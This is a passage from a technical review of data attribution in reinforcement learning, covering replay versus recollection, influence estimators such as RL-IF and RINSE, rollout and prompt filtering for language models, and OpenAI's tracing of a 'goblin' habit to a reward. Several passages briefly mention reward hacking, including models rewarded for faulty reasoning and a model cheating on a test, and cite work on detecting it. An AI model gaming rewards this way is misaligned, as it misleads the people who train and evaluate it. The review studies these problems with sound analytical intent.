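Rege proves that, in general, the recollection effect cannot be calculated from replays, however many are run. This is true even for someone who knows how likely every future was in normal training and how the changed agent would turn out after each one.

The proof uses environments that depend on the agent's internal state. After the first round, the state is 0 if the agent trained normally and −1 if it did not learn from the first record. In the second round, a coin comes up heads with probability $\sigma(\gamma \times \text{state})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the driving example and $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment. The target is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

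In normal training the state is 0, so heads comes up half the time whatever $\gamma$ is. Replay keeps the logged toss and shows no effect from the first record. When the data is re-collected without that record, the probability of heads is 0.12 if $\gamma$ is 2 and 0.88 if $\gamma$ is −2. The record is useful in one environment and harmful in the other, but the logs and replays are identical in both.

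Few environments react to an agent's internal state in this way. In a typical game or simulator, the agent affects the world only through its actions. Rege proves that logged data are then sufficient, provided that the investigator knows the update rule and the policy's action probabilities and can work out the target from the data. The original agent must also have had some chance of producing every future that the changed agent could produce. One can then reweight each logged future by how much more or less likely the changed agent would have been to choose the same actions:

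$$\Lambda = \prod_{s} \frac{\pi_{\text{changed}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

Here $x_s$ is the situation in which the agent took action $a_s$. In the first bandit example, a future in which the agent chose arm 1 gets a weight of 0.50/0.88, or 0.57, and one in which it chose arm 0 gets 0.50/0.12, or about 4.2. The weighted average of the changed agent's final probabilities is 0.69, which matches the result of recollection without requiring anyone to run the changed agent.

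This result is hard to apply in practice because it assumes that the investigator knows how often each future occurs, and a single training run contains only one future. The weights also become unreliable in long runs because each one is a product of ratios, one per action. If a round has 2,048 actions and the ratios vary independently by about 1 per cent, a typical weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 1.6 after one round and about 90 after a hundred rounds, so a few futures would dominate the average.

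The condition can also fail in ordinary training. For instance, a curriculum might test the current network and use the result to choose the next level. The agent's weights would then affect its later experience in a way that an investigator could not identify from the training log without knowing how the curriculum chooses levels.

### Following a record through later rounds

Liu and colleagues try to estimate influence over several rounds without retraining for each record. An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, kept the later data fixed and so estimated only the replay effect. The newer work defines its goal, *RL-LOO*, to include changes in the later data:

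$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\tilde\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ are the final parameters, and $\tilde\theta_{-z}$ are the final parameters after removing $z$ and continuing training. PPO uses each record several times per round, and $z$ is only one of these uses, so removing it leaves the others in place. The target $f$ is the negative of a stand-in for return, which is similar to the one for single rounds but based on the agent's play at the end of the period. A negative value therefore means that removing $z$ would help.

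The estimator, *RL-IF*, follows the small change in the parameters that removing $z$ causes. If $z$ was in a batch of $b$ records, leaving it out initially changes the parameters by $\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z)$, where $\ell$ is the PPO loss. In each later round, step $j$ of the update changes the difference to

$$\Delta_j = (I - \eta H_j)\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0, \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{j-1}, x)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(x \mid \theta_0)^\top.$$

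Here $H_j$ is the average Hessian of the loss over the batch, and $P(x \mid \theta_0)$ is the probability of collecting record $x$. At the start of the round, the parameters are $\theta_0$ and the difference is $\Delta_0$. The $H_j$ term, called the *optimisation effect*, describes how further training shrinks or enlarges the difference. The $B_j$ term, called the *sampling effect*, describes how the changed policy collects different data. Multiplying the final difference by the gradient of $f$ gives the score.

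Suppose the agent has only one parameter, and removing a record changes it by 0.10. If each of the next ten steps multiplies the difference by 0.9, about 0.035 is left at the end. If the sampling term also adds 2 per cent of the original difference (0.002) at every step, the final difference is about 0.048. The algorithm can calculate the scores of all the records together in one backward pass through the saved training run.

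A record's apparent value can change when its influence is measured over several training rounds instead of one. In Lunar Lander, Liu and colleagues show two records that look harmful at first but are beneficial in the long run, and they describe a good record of this kind as one that stabilises the spacecraft. They also find that one-round scores tend to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode. The two records are only an illustration. The target also changes with the period chosen, because it uses the agent's play at the end of that period, so some of the change from harmful to beneficial could come from judging the record by a different policy.

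### How well the scores predict retraining

Removing one record from thousands usually changes the agent too little to measure. Liu and colleagues therefore test their scores with the *linear data modelling score* (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) used to evaluate attribution methods in supervised learning. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, defines it formally as a rank correlation. In the version used here, one draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training records, removes each in turn and retrains. With $I_i$ for the score of record $i$ and $y(S)$ for the actual change in the target after removing $S$,

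$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} I_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}\Big(\big(g(S_1), \dots, g(S_m)\big),\, \big(y(S_1), \dots, y(S_m)\big)\Big).$$

Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the subsets. Suppose the scores predict changes of 5, 2 and −1 for three subsets, and the actual changes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The first two are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.5. A perfect ranking would give an LDS of 1, and random scores would give an LDS of 0 on average.

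The researchers ran the test on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots, over two consecutive rounds of PPO. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each and retrained 32 times for each subset, letting the changed agent collect new data. The table gives averages over three seeds with standard errors.

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
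| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, but by less than two standard errors, so its advantage is likely but not certain. Even the best scores were low. With both effects included, the linear correlations were 0.18 on Ant and 0.27 on HalfCheetah, so RL-IF accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation between subsets on Ant and 7 per cent on HalfCheetah.

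In supervised learning, *MAGIC* (2025) scored close to 1.0 at predicting the effect of removing a small share of the data, while the methods it was compared with often scored below 0.4. *Bergson* (2026) reports comparable scores for the MAGIC method in a test with 400 retrained language models. The best attribution methods can therefore predict the results of retraining almost perfectly when the data set is fixed.

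The comparison is a little unfair to RL-IF, because a method based on tiny changes is likely to struggle when a large share of the data is removed. Liu and colleagues collected 4,096 records per round in their other experiments on these robots, so if they did the same in this test, each subset was half of the data. MAGIC's own scores also fall as more data is removed, with a visible decline at 20 per cent.

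Random variation between training runs also limits the possible score, because an average of 32 runs still contains some noise that even perfect predictions would not match. One could estimate the highest achievable LDS by ranking the subsets using 16 of the runs, ranking them again using the other 16, and comparing the two rankings. If they agreed only weakly, an LDS of 0.2 might be a reasonable result.

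### Why the papers can both be right

Liu and colleagues found almost identical results with and without the sampling effect, and concluded that it adds little beyond optimisation. That is reasonable for their estimator, but the results are weaker evidence about training itself, because both versions leave most of the variation unpredicted. Some of that variation could come from an important sampling effect that RL-IF estimates badly.

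The sampling term requires the probability of collecting a whole record, including the probability of reaching its state, but the researchers use only the probability of the action in that state. If a CoinRun agent starts to jump more, their calculation accounts for more jumps in the places it already visits, but not for the new platforms it will reach. This simplification could lose most of the effect for a walking robot, though it would lose nothing for a bandit, which has no states to reach.

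The test also covered only two rounds. The changed agent collected new data only after the first round, so there was no time for different data to cause further differences in behaviour.

Including the sampling effect did seem to help in one environment, Frozen Lake. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of single records there with the results of 256 retraining runs, again over two rounds. The correlation was 0.69 with both effects, 0.46 with optimisation alone and 0.54 with TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the improvement is uncertain. The learning rate was 50 times as high as on the walking robots, which fits Rege's finding that small steps make replay more accurate.

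Liu and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit on how much the sampling effect can add over many rounds. The limit grows slowly only because the proof assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record. Suppose the sampling effect can add at most about 1 per cent to the optimisation effect in the first round. With the falling learning rate, the limit after 500 rounds is about 7 per cent. If the same 1 per cent could compound in every round, the limit would be more than 140 times the optimisation effect. The paper lists a single learning rate for each environment and doesn't mention decreasing it.

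The theorem also requires the product of the learning rate, the number of steps per round and the curvature of the loss to be below 1. For Ant, the paper lists a learning rate of 0.0001, 20 passes through the data per round and a measured curvature of about 2,400. Even with only one step per pass, the product would be 4.8, so the theorem does not cover the experiment it is meant to explain. That leaves the two-round test as the only evidence that the sampling effect was small on Ant, though the effect may still have been small.

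The papers are consistent with each other. Rege shows what can happen when single experiences have strong effects, while Liu and colleagues tested agents that change gradually over a short period. For an ordinary record among thousands, ignoring the sampling effect for a few rounds is probably a good approximation. The approximation is much riskier for a record that leads an agent to try something new, such as its first success at a difficult task, because replay includes the later successes whether or not the changed agent would have achieved them.

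### An experiment for long training runs

Measuring both effects directly could settle the question for a particular agent. The experiment would continue training from a checkpoint early in a long run in three ways: with all the records kept, with a group of records removed and the later data fixed, and with the same group removed and new data collected. Each version would need many repetitions. The replays with fixed data should use logs from many unchanged runs, to separate the sampling effect from chance variation in a single log. Comparing the average results after 1, 2, 10 and 50 rounds would show whether the difference between replaying fixed data and collecting new data grows.

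Some of the groups should be random, and others should contain records likely to affect exploration. In Frozen Lake, for example, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, so one group could be its first few successes. If collecting new data gave different results from replay for these records but not for random ones, investigators would know when replay is safe to use.

Such an experiment is practical only for small agents. Detecting a change in return one tenth as large as the normal variation between runs would require about 1,600 runs per version. Liu and colleagues' Frozen Lake agent trains for 50 rounds of less than five seconds each, so 1,600 full runs would take about 100 hours on one machine. Larger groups of records should have larger effects and need fewer runs.

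For larger agents, Rege proposes a compromise that allows the data to change for only $L$ rounds. In a simulator, one could take two copies of the agent, only one of which learned from the removed record, and train both on the same new records. The copy that did not learn from it would choose the actions for the first $L$ rounds, and the other copy would choose them after that. This is replay when $L = 0$ and recollection when $L$ covers all the remaining rounds. The error for any smaller $L$ is exactly the sum of the sampling effects in the rounds left out, so one could increase $L$ until the result stopped changing. This could still miss a late change if an early difference took many rounds to affect the result.

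### Filtering several rounds at once

Liu and colleagues use their scores in a training method called *RINSE*, which includes only the optimisation effect. It trains the agent normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average return falls. It then scores every record by its influence on the agent at the end of this period and removes a share of the most harmful ones. Finally, it goes back to the start of the period and trains again on the remaining records.

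The table shows how much experience and time RINSE and the single-round filter IIF each needed to reach the performance of standard PPO, as a percentage of what standard PPO needed.

| Environment | Experience, RINSE | Experience, IIF | Time, RINSE | Time, IIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 75% | 86% | 103% | 110% |
| HalfCheetah | 45% | 58% | 64% | 75% |
| Lunar Lander | 50% | 53% | 90% | 76% |
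| BipedalWalker | 47% | 75% | 68% | 95% |
| Hopper | 64% | 72% | 89% | 95% |
| Frozen Lake | 54% | 64% | 116% | 133% |

RINSE needed the least experience in every environment, but scoring and retraining add 62 to 128 per cent to the computing time of each round, so it was slower than standard PPO on Ant and Frozen Lake. Needing less experience matters most when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot, although the researchers tested only simulated robots. They also used RINSE to make GPT-Neo 2.7B less toxic, and it matched the best result of standard training more than three times as fast.

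RINSE's success is only indirect evidence that the scores are correct, because stopping early when the return falls also helps. On Ant and BipedalWalker, a version with a fixed period learned slowly and erratically. A useful control would keep the early stopping and the second round of training but remove records at random. Removing too many records can also do harm. On HalfCheetah, discarding half or all of the records with negative scores gave a worse final result than no filtering.

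Looking more than about five rounds ahead brought no further benefit, and the longest periods sometimes made the results slightly worse. A record's influence may still last longer than five rounds, because when RINSE retrains, the changed agent learns from data that the original agent collected, which suit it less as the two policies diverge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes plain gradient descent, although several of their agents used Adam. They also acknowledge that it is still unknown when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

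## Attribution in reinforcement learning of language models

A single move in Frozen Lake is a convenient unit for attribution because it has its own state, action and advantage estimate. A single token from a language model seldom means much by itself, so researchers attribute influence to larger units, such as a whole generated answer, the prompt it responds to, or the data source the prompt came from. If one answer is removed, the model can still learn from other answers to the same prompt, but removing the prompt removes all of them, including those not yet generated.

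The reward also differs. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the final result, which is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). For qualities such as helpfulness, the reward usually comes from a learned judge, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, and a learned judge may reward a quirk that nobody intended. In both cases the training records can look normal, because the fault is in the reward.

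A gradient has one number for every parameter, so at 16-bit precision a single gradient of a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 3 gigabytes. Storing one for each of 19,000 prompts would take 57 terabytes. Researchers therefore either compress the gradients or calculate each score immediately and discard the gradient.

Many developers also use a different algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each advantage estimate from the group's rewards:

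$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The right answer gets an estimate of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Without the right answer, the remaining rewards would all be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. "Removing an answer" can therefore mean either skipping its gradient or recalculating the estimates for the remaining answers, and the two may give very different results.

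### Filtering generated answers

Partly for this reason, Shu, Zhang and Hullman use PPO in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*. (A rollout here is a generated answer.) They score each answer $z_i$ by comparing its gradient with that of a set of reference answers that people preferred:

$$\text{Score}(z_i) = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{PPO}}(z_i,\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{ref}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

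The sum covers $m$ reference answers $y$ to prompts $x$. A positive score means that training on $z_i$ should make the reference answers more likely. A wrong answer can have a positive score because PPO trains the model to make that answer less likely. The method discards answers with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

The researchers tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, Olympiad physics problems and questions about everyday behaviour. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions. Scoring took 0.12 seconds per answer, or about a minute per round, but training was shorter overall because the filter discarded more answers as training went on. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

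| Model | Share of answers right: before / PPO / filtered PPO | Questions with at least one right answer: before / PPO / filtered PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 39.3 / 40.3 / 46.1% | 71.5 / 72.7 / 74.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 / 62.0 / 68.4% | 81.0 / 83.6 / 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6 / 59.1 / 69.9% | 85.5 / 85.5 / 86.0% |
| Phi-3-4B | 65.4 / 67.7 / 73.4% | 88.5 / 90.7 / 91.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.0 / 55.7 / 68.3% | 86.3 / 87.6 / 90.4% |

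The paper reports a significant improvement in 36 of 45 comparisons. However, the standard errors come from five runs "of the trained model", which seems to mean that the researchers repeated the test but not the training. If so, the standard errors don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

Discarding a random half of the answers worked less well, so the scores contain useful information. But the filter also uses the reference answers, which ordinary PPO does not. A fairer baseline would add supervised training on those same answers. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding harmful answers and how much from steering the model towards good ones.

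### Right answers from faulty reasoning

One model calculated the price of a drink as 10 − 12 = −2 dollars and then answered 2, which was correct. A checker would reward this as much as a proper solution, but the filter gave it a negative score. To find out how often this happened, the researchers had GPT-4o label the reasoning in all the mathematics answers with correct results. The table compares the answers the filter discarded with those it kept.

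| Model | Faulty logic: discarded / kept | Skipped steps: discarded / kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 9.1 / 3.6% | 30.4 / 18.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.5 / 1.8% | 28.1 / 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7 / 0.6% | 25.7 / 13.1% |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.9 / 0.6% | 23.1 / 10.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.1 / 0.8% | 27.3 / 11.4% |

Both problems were more common among the discarded answers for every model, so the scores reflect something about the reasoning. But most of the flagged answers only skipped steps and contained no errors. If the reference answers spell out their steps, the score would favour answers that do the same, even if it could not detect errors.

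The filter is also poor at detecting bad reasoning in individual answers. Depending on the model, GPT-4o labelled 59 to 75 per cent of the correct answers that the filter discarded as having no errors. These labels are uncertain, because GPT-4o's labels differed from people's on 7 of 100 answers, and for four of the five models faulty logic made up less than 4 per cent of either group. The size of a score is a weak guide to how serious an error is. The answer about the drink scored −0.0005, and another with the same kind of mistake (24 − 30 = 6) scored −0.0972.

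### Scoring prompts, batches and data sources

Other researchers vary the unit of data they evaluate and what they compare it with. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score prompts against a set of validation problems. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, compare each answer with the rest of its batch, so they need no validation set. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, train a separate model on each data source.

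| Method | Unit | Held fixed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Prompt | Answers written before training | 1.2 hours of scoring per 5.2 hours of training |
| Jia and colleagues | Generated answer | Current model and batch | A separate gradient for each answer |
| Huang and colleagues | Data source | Starting model and algorithm | A training run per source, 3 or 7 days each |

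Zhu and colleagues reuse old answers because generating a batch of new ones took 320 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for calculating gradients. The starting model $\pi_0$ writes $K$ answers to each prompt before training. Later, the method estimates the gradient for the current model $\pi_\theta$ by reweighting each token:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \nabla_\theta\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}{\pi_0(a_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}\,\hat A_k$$

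Here $T_k$ is the length of answer $k$, $a_{k,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $s_{k,t}$ is the text before that token. The prompt's score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient for the validation problems. The similarity is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. The model trains on the highest-scoring tenth of prompts for a while, and then the method scores all the prompts again.

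Random projection compresses a gradient by combining its numbers at random into a much shorter list, which should roughly preserve which gradients are similar. In a test on 50 prompts, it preserved only about 13 per cent of the closest matches, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. Projecting only a random tenth of the numbers preserved nearly 80 per cent. The researchers suspect that projection amplifies rounding errors and that using fewer numbers reduces them.

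With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reached the same accuracy as training on all the data in 2.66 times fewer steps, or about 2.2 times less time including scoring. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 70.3 per cent with prompts selected by score, 69.4 per cent with all the data and 68.0 per cent with a random tenth of the prompts in each phase. Selecting prompts by score therefore worked better than selecting them at random, although its advantage over using all the data was mainly speed.

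Zhu and colleagues also compared the gradients directly. At step 200, the gradients from old and new answers had a cosine similarity above 0.6 for 40 of 50 prompts. This is good enough for choosing thousands of prompts, but the estimates may be worse later in training, when the old answers are less like the ones the model would write.

Jia and colleagues multiply each answer's gradient $g_j$ by the average gradient of its batch and discard the answer if the result is negative. An answer with a very large gradient can avoid being discarded because it dominates the average. Suppose a model has one parameter and four answers have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −6. The average is −0.75, so the method keeps the outlier and discards the other three. A second version leaves each answer out of its own average. It discards the outlier, but also the other three, because the outlier still dominates their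 averages. The method requires a batch in which most answers are good and none is extreme.

On GSM8K with GRPO, a model with 1 billion parameters answered 48.3 per cent of problems correctly after standard training, 54.8 per cent with the first version and 54.2 per cent with the second, averaged over five training runs. Removing 5 per cent of answers at random gave 52.1 per cent, and removing 10 per cent gave 45.1 per cent, so results in this set-up vary a lot. The researchers also tested the method on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, but ran each method only once because a run took over 140 hours. The second version solved 43 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 40 per cent for standard training, a difference of one problem.

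Huang and colleagues first traced 1.45 million training problems to 20 original sources. Many popular datasets share the same few sources, so a dataset's name can be misleading about where a model's training data came from. For each source, the researchers then compared the starting model with a model trained on that source alone. This measures what a model can learn from a source by itself, not what it would lose without that source, so two sources that improve the same skill both get credit for it.

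The main test does not check these attributions. The researchers combined them with other measures into a quality score for each of six datasets. The rank correlation between this score and later performance was 0.60 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger. The score includes how much a model improved on one mathematics test after training on the dataset, so it is not surprising that the score predicts improvement on other mathematics tests.

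### Selecting data and explaining behaviour

All of these methods are designed to improve training, and they can do so without explaining anything the model does. A filter that discards many good answers may still speed up learning if it discards more bad ones. But a list of answers that is only slightly better than chance is of little use to a developer who wants to know why a model cheated on a test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies of language models have also found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually reweighting or filtering the data.

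One could turn a selection score into an explanation by replacing the reference answers with examples of the behaviour to be explained. Explaining cheating would take more than one example, because a model can cheat in many ways and the probability of one particular piece of code doesn't measure the probability of cheating. One would then have to check the new scores, as with those for slowing down in Highway, by removing the highest-scoring records and retraining.

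Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace comes closest to this, since it is meant to identify which generated answers taught a model a behaviour. But its targeted scores did not clearly beat a ranking by gradient size, so they may mainly find the steps that changed the model most, regardless of what it learned from them. Other work addresses related problems. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients to catch reward hacking, and *SimHack* (2026) aims to predict before training when detectable hacking will begin.

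### A habit traced to a reward

OpenAI traced one of ChatGPT's habits to a reward rather than to individual records. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI concluded that training the "Nerdy" personality, an optional conversational style, had caused the increase. A reward meant for good answers in that style had also favoured metaphors about creatures.

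Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of responses but contained 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy answer mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average answer in other styles. The personality's instructions, rather than its reward, could explain part of this difference. The Deep Feed (2026) also reports OpenAI's finding that mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it. That fits OpenAI's view that the tendency spread from Nerdy training to other answers, but anything else that made the model more likely to mention goblins could also have raised both rates.

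OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes a later drop in mentions to retiring the personality in March 2026. The drop is weak evidence about training, because retiring a personality that produced two thirds of the mentions would reduce them even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later model without the habit would not show which of these two changes mattered. Training two models that differed only in the reward would isolate the reward's effect.

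Even without that test, OpenAI's account is more useful than a list of influential answers would be, because no single answer about goblins caused the problem. A developer who deleted the worst answers would have left in place the reward that encouraged more of them.

### Amplifier or origin

GPT-5.5 had the habit too, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and The Deep Feed reports that its supervised training data contained many examples of goblins and similar creatures. One model's rewarded answers can end up in the supervised training data of a later model, which learns to imitate them. An investigator who looked only at GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning records could find answers that strengthened the habit and mistake them for its origin.

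The same problem applies to pretraining, the initial training to predict text. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces. Suppose one model mentions goblins in 1 per cent of its answers and another does so once in a million, and both train with a reward that favours goblins. In a round of 512 answers, the first model will produce about five examples to reward. Over a hundred such rounds, the second has only a 5 per cent chance of producing any. Influence scores for the first model could correctly identify the answers that strengthened the habit, but the model could write those answers only because of what it had learned before.

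The GSM8K results are consistent with this. PPO raised LLaMA-3-8B's share of correct answers from 33.0 to 55.7 per cent, but the share of questions it answered correctly at least once rose only from 86.3 to 87.6 per cent. Shu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards abilities it already has, and connect this with similar findings by Yue and colleagues (2025). The pattern did not hold on the physics problems, where the share answered correctly at least once rose from 32.8 to 40.2 per cent. This increase does not prove that the model gained a new ability, because raising the chance of a correct answer from 1 to 10 per cent would raise the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 8 to 57 per cent.

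Some methods make it harder to notice new abilities. If the starting model's stored answers to a prompt are all wrong, the prompt's gradient in Zhu and colleagues' method is zero, so the method cannot identify the prompt as influential, even if the model later learned to solve it. Huang and colleagues do better by recording whether the starting model could already solve each problem, but they label each problem only once. A model that solves a problem half the time both before and after training has a 25 per cent chance of failing first and succeeding later, in which case the method will count the problem as learned.

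To find out whether reinforcement learning created a behaviour, a developer should first measure how common it was in the starting model, using about as many samples as the training used. Finding no examples in 1,000 answers is compatible with a rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a hundred training rounds of 512 answers each would contain about 150 examples, which is enough for a reward to strengthen the behaviour.

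A stronger test would take two versions of the model, one trained with the earlier examples and one without, and train each with and without the suspect reward. If the habit became common only when both the examples and the reward were present, neither would be the sole cause. This would be feasible for supervised data like GPT-5.5's goblin examples, but repeating the pretraining of a large model would usually cost too much. Without such a test, evidence that training rewarded a behaviour, including OpenAI's evidence about the July 2026 incident, supports the claim that reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour, but not that the behaviour began during reinforcement learning.
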